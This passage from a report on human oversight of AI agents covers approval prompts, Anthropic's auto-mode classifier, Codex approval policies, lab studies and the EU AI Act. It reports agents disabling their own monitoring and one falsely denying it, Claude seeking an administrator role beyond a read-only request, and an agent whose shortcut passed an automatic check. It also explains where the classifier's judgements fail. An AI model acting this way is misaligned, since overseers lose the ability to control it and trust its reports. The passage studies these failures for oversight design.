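Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the predictions improved but compatibility was between 40% and 76%. Their remedy is to add a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version got right:

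new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A higher λ makes the update more compatible. At first this reduces accuracy only slightly, but beyond a certain point the developer has to choose between compatibility and accuracy. The penalty applies to everything the old version did well, including cases where no user trusted it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, a 2020 follow-up, therefore adapts the penalty to each user.

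This conflict differs from the one in the operating room because the person's model was right until the developer changed the AI. Warning players that Marvin now fails on different objects might save them much of the relearning, but the experiment didn't include such a warning.

### Building common ground with a language model

Marvin's players could learn only from its mistakes, but people working with a language model can also ask it what it means. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how well this works. Common ground is what both sides of a conversation know and know they share.

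In one experiment, a Helper sees a pattern of four puzzle pieces and tells a Worker how to build it from a set of 24 pieces. Forty people each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's board. The same four pieces appeared in every puzzle, so a pair could save effort by agreeing on names for them, as people do in similar experiments.

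Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, but they didn't improve with practice in either condition. People did most of the adapting. The model's messages sometimes included the code numbers its software used for the pieces, and some participants began writing "ID16" instead of describing a pattern. The model kept repeating long descriptions after the person had shortened theirs.

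There were fewer questions and corrections without a view of the board, although you would expect more. The model's replies may have discouraged people from asking questions or correcting it. When one Worker asked "is that right?", the model said it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. Corrections also didn't always last. After one Helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, it placed the same piece the wrong way round again in the next puzzle.

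Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer one may retain corrections better. A shared view made up for some of the lost corrections, because a Helper who could see the wrongly turned piece could ask for the correction again.

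## Coding agents and the people who approve their commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Most of those commands are harmless, but a few could delete data or change systems that other people depend on. Anthropic has published detailed figures on what happened when the agent asked for permission each time and what changed when another program took over most of the approvals.

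### From asking every time to a classifier

By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. About half of command-line users had also written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

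In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode, Claude Code searches files and takes other read-only actions without a check. It also edits files inside the project freely, because the programmer can review those edits in the project's version history. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model instructed to block anything irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment.

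The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
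| **Quick check only** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both checks** | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking only harmless actions would be blocked 20 times in about 5,000 checked actions, so a session that reaches 20 blocks probably has a real problem. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends the session. In that situation, the scheduling agent Friday made the decision itself, cancelling a research meeting when its five minutes ran out.

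### An administrator's role for someone who wanted to read the bills

In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked it.

The administrator role also allows reading the bills, so the action would presumably have passed a check on whether it achieved the stated goal. But it far exceeded the "read-only" limit in the request.

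This classifier works from a very thin estimate of what the user has in mind. It reads the user's messages and a list of the places the user trusts, which by default contains only the code repository they are working in. It counts anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is a question under these rules and doesn't authorize a fix. Anthropic gives two more examples, adapted from its incident log:

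| What the user said | What the agent tried to do | Why the classifier should block it |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches on the remote server | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | The job may belong to someone else |

ProvenanceGuard, described earlier, looks for a similar mismatch between request and action, but it also uses the results of the agent's earlier steps. Anthropic's classifier sees neither those results nor the agent's explanations. Its designers wanted it to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said", because an agent could otherwise persuade it to approve an action. This is close to the opposite of model reconciliation, in which the robot's explanation is meant to change the reviewer's mind. Because the classifier doesn't see earlier results, it can't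 tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up if the user never mentioned it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the recorded history of the code. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. It is hard to infer from a transcript what a user meant by such a short request, but the user could answer a clarifying question in seconds.

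### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. They worked in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The classifier then judged the same commands.

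The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, which suggests that the testers and the classifier missed harmful commands for some of the same reasons.

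Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who answered fastest.

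The setting probably influenced the results in both directions. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, but the testers had nothing to lose if someone else's files disappeared, and they knew less than an owner would about which commands belonged there. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a program that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053. The 0.4% false-alarm rate makes it unlikely that the classifier was blocking commands indiscriminately, though that rate comes from a different test of an earlier version.

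Anthropic studied sessions from people's own projects in May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

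All of this compares the classifier with how people typically respond to approval prompts. Anthropic conceded in the earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### What a prompt is worth

The break-even error rate in the off-switch game depends on which mistakes people make, and Claude Code's users mostly err by approving dangerous commands. They refuse only 3% of permission prompts, so they can't be refusing many more than 3% of the harmless commands. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Asking people who answer this way seldom stops useful work, but it adds little safety and mainly takes up their time.

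Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. Both numbers are invented, but the catch rates below come from the testers. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would answer about 7,400 prompts for each one they stopped, which would take about ten hours. If they caught 5%, they would answer 20,000 prompts, which would take about 28 hours.

Interruptions also limit what the agent can do while its user is away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning.

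### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate at which they rejected individual commands.

Anthropic attributes this to habit. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day but far fewer plans. The decline from 17% to 5% fits this explanation, but testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had much time to get tired. They may have brought the habit from other work, or they may never have been able to judge the commands.

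Another possible explanation is that plans have more faults than commands. Attentive users would produce the same figures if they had good reason to change 39% of plans and 3% of commands. A high approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and boredom can't be the cause. The tester study rules out this explanation for commands, because people approved most of the swapped commands even though all of them were dangerous. Anthropic didn't run a matching test with faults planted in plans.

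A third explanation is that people have expectations about plans but often have none about individual commands. Someone who asks for a login page has a rough idea of the steps involved, and will notice if the plan includes replacing the database. With a command, they have to work out what the code does, and many users will have made no prediction to compare that with. On this view, those users can't run the conflict test that the permission prompt relies on.

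Rejecting a plan doesn't always mean it was faulty. Air traffic controllers turned down a quarter of their own earlier solutions, and users of web agents sometimes discovered what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else. Some of the 39% will be people changing their minds, which wastes little effort before any work has started.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by planting the same fault, such as deleting a folder the user needs, in a plan for some people and in a command for others. The fault would have to appear at the same point in the session, after equally few interruptions. If people still caught it more often in the plan, neither fatigue nor a difference in quality could be the reason. The third explanation seems the most promising because it also accounts for the poor results early in the session, but the existing data can't show whether it is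 right.

Even so, if an agent can ask the user only a few questions, its designer has good reason to make them about the plan. Commands would still need checks, because a user could approve a plan to "set up billing access" without any hint that the agent would use an administrator's role.

### How Codex decides when to ask

Codex keeps two settings apart. As OpenAI describes them, the sandbox determines what the agent is technically able to do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. OpenAI lists three common policies:

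- **Untrusted:** Codex asks before any command that isn't on a trusted list.
- **On request:** Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- **Never:** Codex doesn't ask.

An approval request goes to the user unless they choose Auto-review, which sends it to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request, not the limits on the main agent. The second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat approval as an obstacle. With Auto-review, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

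Codex asks the user when an action crosses a preset boundary, while Claude Code's classifier tries to judge whether the user authorized that particular action. Neither estimates whether the action would surprise the user. Both let the agent rewrite files inside the project without asking, even though a programmer may care a great deal about how those files look.

Some engineers have set their own limits on what agents can do without approval. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Vorwerck reports that Zhou now uses auto mode for all coding, but still reads each of Claude's pull request reviews before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking every step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Another, at Garner Health, has set auto mode not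 to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, but they still make exceptions for actions that could do a lot of damage and for messages that colleagues will assume contain the sender's own judgement.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because automated monitoring can miss problems.

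### Instructions that agents read as permission

OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 that show why this advice still matters. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the Slack history as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't class them among its most severe.

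Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they had noticed the conflict themselves. They then treated a routine instruction as permission instead of asking. Anthropic's classifier makes the same kind of mistake when it interprets "clean up the PR" too broadly. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

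These cases support having someone other than the agent decide what an instruction covers. They are weaker evidence for approval prompts, because a tired user might well approve a request to change an alert setting in the middle of a long repair. The false denial is a separate problem, because a person can't rely on asking the agent afterwards what it did.

Anthropic's test data provides another reason to keep people involved. An employee had refused each of the 52 overreaching actions at the time, or someone had flagged it later. If users stop looking at commands, Anthropic will have fewer new examples of actions people object to, and the classifier may not keep up with changes in what users want.

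### What people need in order to notice

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person in the loop achieves little by itself. They say effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and being able to step in before a failure spreads. The builders of the agents they studied mostly provided the ability to step in and some control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh also warn that an agent that usually works is harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

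Their best example comes from a biology laboratory that tested coding agents by asking one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

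The agent destroyed nothing and stayed inside its project, so there was no reason for auto mode's classifier to intervene. A prompt about an individual command would not have helped much either. The researcher caught the problem because they had a mental model of how the analysis should go and enough of a record to compare with it.

Such records are often unreadable. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They want builders to show only the few signs that matter for the task. In another test at the laboratory, an agent had to work out when a walking fly's feet were on the ground. The researcher could plot the positions of the left and right legs and see at a glance whether they alternated, as they should. But the plot would still have looked plausible if the agent had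 shifted every label by one video frame, so a sign that reveals one error can miss another.

Passi and Singh also want agents to include deliberate friction, meaning points where the user has to stop and inspect the work. These stops resemble the approval prompts that Anthropic has just removed, but differ in how many there are and what the user can learn from each one. The primer includes no experiment measuring how much better well-placed stops would work. It also recommends that employers give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Otherwise reviewers become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

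Knowing more about a system doesn't necessarily make people more watchful. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate mistakes. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers think understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. The study is small, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the finding is tentative.

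### Oversight duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Ordinary programming isn't on the list, so the requirement doesn't cover most uses of a coding agent. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page is still the most detailed official statement of what a human overseer should be able to do. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

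- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it has done
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop

An approval prompt gives people some power to override and stop the agent. It barely helps with the first three, the same three that Passi and Singh found missing.

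These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately. If two reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and made their mistakes independently, together they would catch only about 25% of the errors.

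*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A system that relied on approval prompts could get credit on a checklist for having a person who can refuse any action, even though an experiment like the one with the 1,053 testers would show that the person hardly ever refuses.
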